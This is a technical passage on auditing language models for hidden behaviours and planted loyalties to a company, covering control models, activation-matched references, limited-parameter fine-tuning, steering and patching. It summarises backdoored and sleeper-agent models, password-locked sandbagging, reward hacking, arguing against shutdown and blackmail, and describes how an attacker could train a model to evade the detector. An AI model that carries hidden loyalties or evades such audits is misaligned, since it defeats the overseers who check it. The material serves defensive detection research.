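An outside auditor who has a name to investigate can rarely compare the suspect model with a matched control. Training a control for the retailer's model requires the year of chats, the training recipe and a list of the sentences to remove. The retailer has the chats and the recipe, but nobody can write the list without already knowing that staff favoured one ink supplier, and by then the audit is largely over. 2vane could build a control that differed by about 120 tokens only because it had planted the loyalty.

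### Substitutes that already exist

The public base model is the easiest substitute to obtain, and the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* relies on it. If the base model replaces the control in the difference-in-differences, the placebos still remove the drift that all companies share. In the earlier worked example, the result would be 0.35 instead of 0.30, and the extra 0.05 is movement unrelated to the recommendations. If customers had spent the year complaining about this supplier's deliveries, such movement could have made up most of the 0.35, and the auditor could not have distinguished it from the effect of the recommendations. A base model may also have the preference already, in which case subtraction removes that preference from the result.

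For popular base models, other people's fine-tunes can serve as a reference distribution. Suppose an auditor computes the same figure in 39 of them and finds an average of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The suspect model's 0.35 is then about four standard deviations above the average and ranks first of 40, for a p-value of 0.025. This rules out the possibility that almost any fine-tuning would produce such a high figure for the supplier's name. But if none of the 39 developers trained on chats about printer ink, the comparison can't show whether the suspect model learned to favour the supplier or was only trained on text that mentions it. One model from another office retailer would be more useful here than dozens of medical or coding models.

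If the base model isn't public, the auditor can still compare the supplier with placebo entities within the suspect model alone. The customer-service manner affects every company's name, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison. But everything the model learned about the supplier before fine-tuning remains, so a supplier with better reviews than its rivals would stand out along a praise direction even in a model that nobody had tampered with.

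A probe trained on known organisms needs no second version of the suspect. Anthropic built its sleeper-agent probes from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two behaviours, insulting the user and writing vulnerable code. It is not known whether a similar question about favouring a company would expose a loyalty. Such a probe detects when a model is about to misbehave, so it may show nothing on off-trigger prompts. A probe trained on loyal organisms instead may miss a loyalty to a different principal, because 2vane found that a direction for one principal did not work for another. A low score from either kind of probe therefore doesn't rule out a loyalty.

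### A control trained to copy the suspect

The auditor can also train a control. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to do it without the suspect's data or recipe. They take a public model, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The suspect itself doesn't change. If h_S and h_R are the activations of the suspect and of the reference being trained, the training minimises

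L = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_ℓ ‖h_R,ℓ(x) − h_S,ℓ(x)‖²

over N prompts x and all layers ℓ. Haselhorst and colleagues got slightly better results by dividing each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, which stops the later layers from dominating, and by matching every token position. They then score each new prompt by the gap that remains at its last token:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_R,ℓ(x), h_S,ℓ(x))]

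The reference should not learn the suspect's rare behaviour, because the harmless prompts used for matching contain no examples of it. If fine-tuning shifted the suspect's activations by g on every prompt and by a further t on prompts that meet the trigger condition, the reference can bring its loss close to zero by learning g alone, leaving a gap of about t on trigger prompts. A stray trigger prompt in the training text has little effect, because with 10,000 prompts, 16 per update and a single pass, it appears in only one of 625 updates. If a behaviour is common in the training text, the reference learns it too and the gap disappears.

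The argument also assumes that training on harmless text doesn't transfer t along with g, which isn't guaranteed when both models share a base. The cat-loving organism acquired its preference from lists of numbers, and activations are a much richer training signal. A broad preference might therefore transfer to the reference and shrink the gap, though the results below show that conditional behaviours did not transfer completely.

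Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover ordinary requests, plus a few groups close to the triggers. In the table, z is the number of standard deviations by which prompts score above harmless ones. Near-misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the behaviour. The last column shows how well the ten highest-scoring groups are ordered, from 0 (none is related to the behaviour) to 1 (the ideal order). Random orders average 0.01 to 0.02.

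| Suspect's behaviour | z, trigger | z, near-misses | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Gives sexist answers to openly racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Gives federal staff left-leaning policy answers | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Writes hateful messages after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
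| Drops safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
| Drops safeguards after a secret suffix (model 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Drops safeguards after a secret suffix (model 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
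| Games the grading of coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |

The trigger prompts score impressively high, but an auditor wouldn't have them. Related prompts also score high, which helps in practice. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books reached a z of 6.1, although they don't set off the quotations. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series reached 2.7 (5.0 elsewhere in the preprint). An auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts would have had a good idea of what to try next.

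### How often would it raise a false alarm?

The preprint gives no false-positive rate. Its cut-off, a z of 1.645, corresponds to the top 5% of groups, or about 26 of the 518, in any model, including a harmless one. Clearing the cut-off therefore can't show that a model has a hidden behaviour. Measuring the false-positive rate would require running the method on many harmless fine-tunes and counting how often the top of the list looks suspicious. The preprint reports only one comparison of this kind. For the Qwen2.5 result, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base model to match the chat version and found that politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest gap of any group. When they did the same with Llama 2, these topics scored below average. The gap is therefore specific to Qwen's later training, but as they point out, it doesn't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately.

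Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether some groups score high in every model, by comparing each of ten models' rankings with the behaviours of the other nine. In most mismatched pairs, no related group reached the top ten. Among the exceptions, the deployment-tag model ranked the groups related to the Shakespeare model's behaviour better than the Shakespeare model did (0.54 against 0.30), so an auditor reading its list could easily have suspected the wrong behaviour.

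The results depend heavily on the anchor. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen organisms lowered the trigger scores from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0, and the top-ten ratings from 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.10 and zero. Most results also come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much a list would change with another seed.

An attacker who knows about the method can penalise the suspect during training for departing from the anchor on near-misses and ordinary prompts. In the only test, the mildest penalty cut the backdoor's activation rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st place. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the behaviour. But a principal might accept a loyalty that works half the time, and an auditor would probably not read as far as the 31st group.

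### From groups of prompts to a list of names

Haselhorst and colleagues did not test lists of entities, so the following procedure is an inference from their design.

1. Remove every prompt that names a candidate from the harmless text, then train two references on separate halves of what is left.
2. Insert every candidate's name into the same templates, using half of the templates with each reference.
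3. For each prompt, record the gap as a vector, h_S − h_R, at a layer and token position chosen beforehand.
4. Average the gaps for each name and subtract the average for comparable names. This is D with the reference as the control.
5. Take the inner product of the two versions of D. Errors peculiar to one reference or one set of templates then average out, as in the split-half estimate.

The vectors are preferable to the published score, which adds up cosine distances. These distances can't be negative, and they would probably be larger for rare names simply because the reference was trained on little similar text.

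A reference built without the ink supplier's name, as in step 1, can't capture the harmless effects of fine-tuning on that name, such as making it familiar. The supplier would therefore stand out even if the retailer's staff had never recommended it. Including neutral mentions would let the reference capture the familiarity, but it might also capture some of the favouritism. An auditor could run both versions. A gap that remains when neutral mentions are included is stronger evidence of favouritism. If the gap disappears, either familiarity or favouritism could have caused it.

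A plain mention of the politician may also reveal only some narrow loyalties. For a loyalty that operates only under a narrow condition, a harmless question about the principal is a near-miss. In the near-miss column, two of the four organisms that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves scored 3.7, but the other two scored only 0.5 and 0.9. This inference assumes that narrow loyalties resemble these organisms.

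### Training the suspect a little further

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without comparing activations. They built five model organisms from Qwen3-8B, each of which misbehaves only when its system prompt indicates that nobody reviews its answers. The behaviours are agreeing with faulty reasoning, ignoring obvious risks, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against the shutdown of AI systems and recommending tempting but harmful shortcuts. Each organism has a control model trained on the same user requests but with good answers.

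Ten behavioural attacks failed to distinguish the organisms from the controls. Five supplied the start of the model's reply, such as an opening that commits it to explaining why it cuts lists short. The other five dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text about an assistant with the behaviour. Kane and colleagues generated 100 completions per attack and model and had a language model judge whether each one revealed the behaviour. The rates for organisms and controls were indistinguishable. This may be partly because the attacks themselves describe the behaviour, so a control can continue the description as fluently as an organism. None of the attacks used the instructions that switch the behaviour on, which an auditor wouldn't know.

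Their own method trains the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. If e(p) is the behaviour's score after training, then

R(p) = e(p) / e(1)

is the share of the effect of unrestricted training that the restricted training achieves. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights, presumably because it only has to lose the condition and not learn the behaviour from scratch. With 450 examples, 100 steps and 5% of the weights, all five organisms showed the behaviour more than their controls did. If p is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn equally well.

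The method can also work without a control model. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five organisms on examples of all five behaviours. At 5%, every organism except the one that leaves tasks unfinished recovered nearly all of its own behaviour but not the others. They found the same pattern in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found neither of those two behaviours in the model.

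There is no evidence on whether the method detects loyalty. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their behaviour clearly, which excluded the model with a secret loyalty to Russian interests. The method separated all seven from the original Qwen3-14B. One of them treats a particular organisation differently, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, but the examples used to test it concerned bookshops and choirs, so the result shows a readiness to praise but not whom the model favours. Comparing a model with the original also doesn't remove any of the drift. The study established no false-positive or false-negative rates, and the method requires examples of the target behaviour.

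An auditor could adapt the method to entities by training the retailer's model on answers that blatantly favour the ink supplier and, separately, on the same answers with each rival's name. If the model learns the supplier's version with 5% of the weights but not the rivals' versions, it may already favour the supplier, or it may just learn faster about a company it knows well. Training on answers that criticise the supplier would help to distinguish these explanations, because familiarity should speed up training on both kinds of answer, but favouritism should speed it up only on the favourable ones.

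### Screening a thousand names

Any of these methods becomes less reliable when the auditor applies it to a long list. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 governments, companies and people, one of whom is the principal, with a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent entities. The test will flag about 10 of the 999 innocent ones, so even if it always flags the principal, only about one in eleven flagged names will be correct. A model with no principal would also produce about ten flagged names, so the number of flags is almost no help in determining whether a model is loyal to anyone.

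If the auditor again divides a 5% threshold by the number of names (the Bonferroni correction), each name must pass at the 0.005% level. If innocent scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.89 standard deviations. A principal whose score averages 3 would pass the lower threshold 75% of the time but the higher one only 19%. A less strict correction, which limits the share of false names among those flagged, hardly helps because its threshold is nearly the same when there is only one true principal.

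The auditor can do better by retesting every name that passes at 1%, about eleven in all, with four times as many new prompts. If the noise comes only from the choice of prompts, this halves the noise and raises the principal's average score to 6. The correction then has to cover only these names.

| Procedure | Expected false alarms | Chance of flagging the principal |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 1% | 10 | 75% |
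| One test at 0.005% | 0.05 | 19% |
| Test at 1%, then retest at 0.45% | 0.05 | 75% |

These figures assume that the normal distribution holds far out in the tail, which the auditor can't check with 1,000 names. A rank-based test avoids this assumption but needs 19,999 placebos to reach a p-value of 0.005%. The number of tests also grows from 1,000 to 40,000 if the auditor tries every name at ten layers and two token positions with two scores, instead of choosing one layer, position and score beforehand.

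Retesting removes only the false alarms caused by noise. A company that was prominent in the training data for an innocent reason will score high again on any new set of prompts. The auditor therefore needs the tests described earlier for the remaining names, which use harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, the company's other names, and purchasing decisions with varied stakes.

A short list also makes the more compute-intensive methods practical. Kane and colleagues' 993 training runs on their five organisms took 291 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 18 minutes each. One run for each of 1,000 names would take about as long, not counting repeats or runs for rivals, but eleven names would take just over three hours. At the earlier rate of 400 conversations per candidate, a black-box search would need 4,400 conversations instead of 400,000.

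## Does the geometric difference cause the behaviour?

After the retests, the auditor of the retailer's model may be left with one name, the ink supplier's, and a direction along which the model's activations on that name differ from those on a control name. This direction may help cause the model to recommend the supplier, or it may be a by-product of training that later layers never use. The auditor can't tell which by only reading activations, and has to change them while the model runs to see whether the recommendations change too.

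### Why a good detector may not control anything

Suppose the later layers turn the activation h into a score y = v·h, and a higher score makes a recommendation more likely. Real layers aren't linear, but the simple case shows the problem. Adding α times a unit vector d changes the score by

α (v·d)

which is zero if d is perpendicular to v, however well d separates the two models. Suppose the suspect lies 5 standard deviations above the control along one axis and 1 above it along another, and the later layers use only the second. A probe will rely mostly on the first axis, which has an AUROC of 0.9998 by itself, against 0.76 for the second. Steering along the first axis will do nothing.

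Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, describe a case like this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with no fine-tuning involved. They asked the model about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question made it refuse even less often. Steering along a second direction that also detected invented entities, built from the output weights of cautious opening words minus those of confident ones, reduced the made-up answers to about 40%.

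Galeone and colleagues compared both detecting directions with a controlling direction, which they built by subtracting the output weights of compliant words from those of refusal words. The cosine with the controlling direction was 0.12 for the detecting direction built from cautious words, an angle of about 83°, and −0.06 for the one built from activations. Two unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine for the cautious-word direction was always between 0.12 and 0.20, and the researchers call it a robust signature of the gap between detection and control.

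The word lists may explain much of that consistency. Both directions promote "I" and penalise "The", while one promotes "It" and the other penalises it. If the words' vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 in every model, because the lists were the same. The behavioural results are better evidence. Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. When they tried to control whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single direction both detected the formatting and removed it, and none of 100 random directions had any effect.

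They also rotated the detecting direction by 15° towards the controlling one. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false alarm among 55 questions about real entities. The rotation may not explain the increase, because in a smaller test the two unrotated directions produced almost as many refusals (85% and 80%) as the rotated one (90%).

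Ferrando and colleagues had more success in the same model, where their "unknown" direction both detected unfamiliar names and increased refusals. Their best features came from the middle layers and their vectors were very long, whereas Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unknown names at layer 22 and saw no change in refusals. Whether a feature that detects unfamiliar names also affects refusals may therefore depend on the layer and strength of the intervention.

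### Detecting backdoors and switching them off

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, published in 2024, are an early example of detection without a test of control, as Anthropic did not report steering the model with them. Whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor was one of the most prominent features in the middle layers, and for coding questions it could account for the largest direction of variation. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so a detector didn't need to be close to the backdoor's mechanism to work well. The same method separated nothing in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. Anthropic warned that the prominence might be an artefact of how the backdoors were inserted.

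Harabor and colleagues later ran that test in *Ghost Hunt*, and steering along probe directions did no better than steering along random ones. Steering along a direction built from the trigger did better, so the problem seems to be the probe's direction rather than steering itself.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the behaviour instead, learning vectors that make a model perform its backdoored action without the trigger. They then interpreted the vectors to identify the trigger, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A forum post, *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, reports similarly mixed results in Gemma 3 12B. A probe could detect when the model was about to blackmail an executive, but steering along the probe's direction had little effect. Steering along a direction for the model's emotional state made blackmail more or less likely.

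### Steering, removing and copying

Adding the supplier's direction to the control model tests whether the direction is enough to produce the favouring. Removing it from the suspect tests whether the suspect needs it. The usual way to remove a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero:

h′ = h − (h·d) d

Zero may be an abnormal value. If the component is usually about 40 in the control and 43 in the suspect, this moves the activation by 43 units to undo a difference of 3. It is gentler to give the suspect the control's value on the same prompt:

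h_S′ = h_S + ((h_C − h_S)·d) d

The same idea applies to a whole activation, or to the output of one component, such as an attention head, which moves information between token positions. The researcher runs both models on the same text and replaces one model's values with the other's. Copying from the control into the suspect tests whether this removes the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the copied values can transmit it. If the researcher copies the control's entire residual stream at every position, and fine-tuning changed only earlier layers, the suspect will answer exactly as the control does. This result narrows down the layers but doesn't show which direction matters.

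All three interventions disturb the model, so each needs a comparison with an equally large disturbance that has no special meaning. For steering, the comparison is random vectors of the same length, and for copying, it is randomly chosen components. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports an experiment that tried to steer which of two conflicting sources Gemma relied on. The chosen direction changed the source in 28 of 960 cases and random directions in 2, so the direction had a small but real effect. But the wording changed in 83 cases with the chosen direction and in 39 with random ones, so counting any change in the text as success would have greatly overstated the direction's effect.

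Random vectors are still a weak control. In the linear example, a random direction in 3,584 dimensions typically has about a sixtieth of the effect of the best one, so almost any direction that carries real content should have a larger effect. Vectors from other comparisons, scaled to the same length, are a stricter control. The researcher could use the difference between two harmless fine-tunes, which a probe can separate just as well, or the difference-in-differences for a rival supplier.

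The model must also still write normally. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), strong steering made Llama 3.2 1B's answers degenerate into repetition. A model that repeats one phrase no longer recommends the ink supplier, but it has not been repaired. The damage can also be subtler. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example in which steering changed a Llama model's answer about deceiving its developers from no to yes, but also turned its formal prose into banter. Researchers should therefore test accuracy on unrelated questions and read some of the answers.

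### What a null result at one layer shows

A study of Gemma 2 9B looked for effects of corporate identity, the company the model represents. In its first phase, described in the repository *Technical AI Safety*, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) set one of six identity conditions for each of 774 completions. Probes at all 42 layers did no better than a bag-of-words baseline, so they were probably detecting the words of the prompt. The model promoted a fictional company, NovaCorp, more often than Google (95.8% against 77.1%), which suggests that it was following instructions rather than drawing on what it knew about either company.

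In the second phase, the study fine-tuned the model on business documents. *Who Do You Think You Are?*, the final post of the series, reports that this shifted the model's refusals and left a detectable representation at layer 3, but the model didn't promote the company unless the prompt led it to. The study describes the layer-3 signal as genuine but not causal. This is plausible because layer 3 is close to the input words, and training on documents in a particular style could leave a trace there unrelated to refusals. But the study is unreviewed, and a null result at one layer leaves several other explanations open.

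A signal that appears to have no effect at one layer may matter at another. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, subtracting the refusal direction at layer 0 of Llama 3.2 1B left the answers unchanged, and the model still refused. The same procedure at layer 13 removed the refusals. A researcher who tested only layer 0 would have wrongly concluded that the model's representation of refusal plays no part in refusing. In another demonstration, an attempt to redirect the model from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer, so the middle layer isn't always a safe choice for entities either.

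Steering can affect refusals in Gemma 2 9B itself. At layer 20, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) induced refusals on 8 of 50 harmless requests by raising the values of 250 features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered at the same layer and, in four of six cases, shifted the model's stated reason for refusing towards the intended one. Neither result shows that the corporate signal would affect refusals at layer 20.

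A small test can also miss a small effect. If steering changes 28 in 960 answers, as in *Hidden Commitment*, there is a 23% chance that it changes none in a sample of 50. If the refusal rate stays exactly the same as the vectors get longer, the researcher should check that they were long enough and that the code was adding them at all, because a long enough vector usually disrupts the text whatever its direction. The best check is a positive control, which means adding a direction known to affect the behaviour at the same layer and relative strength.

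The result also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. A trace of company documents could affect which products the model recommends without affecting whether it refuses harmful requests. If fine-tuning also changed later layers, those layers may restore the behaviour after an early intervention. For the ink supplier, a null result at layer 3 would show only that this direction, at these strengths, did not noticeably affect the measured behaviour.

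### Where the model changed and what it relies on

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that the size of a layer's change is a poor guide to where to intervene. They retrained all the weights of four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would harm the fine-tuned models' performance, and selected the 400 connections with the largest estimated effect. Corrupting these lowered performance by 79–86%. Corrupting 400 random connections also did substantial damage, lowering performance by 44–67%.

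Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where representations or attention changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

Part of the mismatch is expected. A change made in layer 5 can still be present in the residual stream at layer 25, along with everything added in between. A component can also be essential without having changed. For example, a model can't classify a review without the parts that process English, which it had before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured what the fine-tuned model needs for its task, not what makes it behave differently from the original. Copying components between the two versions is a more direct way to identify the cause of that difference.

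### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a LoRA fine-tune that gives harmful medical advice. The experimenter divided the model into 1,008 parts, consisting of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately. The experimenter then searched for parts whose values, when copied from the original model on the same prompt, made the fine-tune prefer safe answers to multiple-choice questions. The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

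The experimenter tested these heads on 36 new questions. A language model graded the written answers without knowing which version had produced them.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tune with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tune with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tune with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

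Copying the heads nearly restored the original model's behaviour, and accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 100%. But the experiment compared the chosen heads with 17 random parts only on the multiple-choice score. Copying the chosen heads raised this score by 8.0, against 1.5 for the random parts. It also raised the corresponding score on the science questions by 4.3, against 0.2 for the random parts, so some of the repair may be a general push towards correct answers rather than the removal of harmful medical advice.

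The reverse test gave a different result, but it used a different intervention. The experimenter took the average difference between the two models' activations and added it to the original model at layer 15. The original's preference for safe multiple-choice answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 19.9. By this measure, the difference vector had made the model harmful, but the model's written answers changed much less. Safe answers fell from 14 of 15 to 9 with the difference vector and to 12 with the random vector. Only two answers were unsafe with the difference vector, compared with one with the random vector.

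The experimenter suggests that a fine-tune of this kind is easy to undo but hard to reproduce, because training redistributed what the model could already do and left no compact component to copy into another model. The results don't establish this asymmetry. Copying heads worked for undoing the fine-tune and adding a vector failed to reproduce it, but the experimenter never tried to reproduce it by copying the harmful model's 17 heads into the original. Removing the vector from the harmful model also only partly repaired it, so a single vector may just be a weaker tool than a set of heads.

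The parts that the adapter changed most were, if anything, slightly less likely to affect behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.167), which agrees with Li and colleagues. The repair also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, where copying 14 parts raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. It had seemed to fail on this model until the experimenter loosened one search setting. However, each model had only one training run. The search also needed questions that provoke the harmful behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty doesn't have.

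### A causal test for one entity

Harmful medical advice concerns no particular entity, so a repair only has to make the answers safe. For the retailer's model, the intervention should remove the favouring of the ink supplier and leave the rival suppliers as they were. Let F(e) be how often the suspect recommends company e when a customer asks whether to buy from it or compare prices first, and F′(e) the same rate after the intervention. The effect specific to the target t is

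C = [F(t) − F′(t)] − mean over placebos p of [F(p) − F′(p)]

Each question should name only one company. If a question named both the supplier and a rival, a drop in recommendations for one could raise recommendations for the other, so the rival would no longer be a placebo.

The figures below are invented. "Facts" is the share of factual questions about the supplier that the model answers correctly, and "Other" is the share of unrelated questions it answers correctly.

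| Version of the model | Recommends supplier | Recommends rivals | Facts | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 77% | 40% | 90% | 92% |
| Supplier-specific direction removed | 45% | 39% | 89% | 92% |
| General praise direction removed | 44% | 12% | 90% | 91% |
| Supplier's name made unrecognisable | 40% | 40% | 8% | 92% |
| Random direction removed | 76% | 40% | 90% | 92% |
| Matched control, unaltered | 42% | 40% | 88% | 92% |

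Removing the supplier-specific direction gives C = 32 − 1 = 31 points and brings the suspect close to the control. Removing the praise direction lowers recommendations of the supplier just as much, but C is only 5 points because recommendations of its rivals fall almost as much. Making the name unrecognisable gives the highest C, 37 points, but this only shows that a model can't favour a company it doesn't recognise. Without the questions about facts, this would look like the best result in the table.

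Where the researcher intervenes also affects what the placebos can show. Removing a direction only at the tokens of the supplier's name can't affect the rivals, because their prompts don't contain that name. The researcher therefore has to remove it at the rivals' names as well. If this lowers recommendations for them too, the direction probably represents approval of companies in general, and the fine-tuning may have taught the model to produce more of it for this supplier.

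The researcher can test this further by adding the direction to the control. If adding it at the supplier's name makes the control recommend the supplier more often, the direction is enough to produce at least part of the favouring. If adding it at a rival's name also makes the control recommend that rival more often, the direction represents favouring a company but not which company to favour, and the researcher still has to find what connects it to the supplier. Copying attention heads from the suspect into the control could help, because some of those heads may pass information from the supplier's name to the position where the model writes its recommendation.

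As with the other measures, the researcher should test C on fresh prompts and on a second suspect trained with a new seed. The first model's direction may not carry over to the second, so they should derive a new one by the same procedure and check whether removing it has the same effect.
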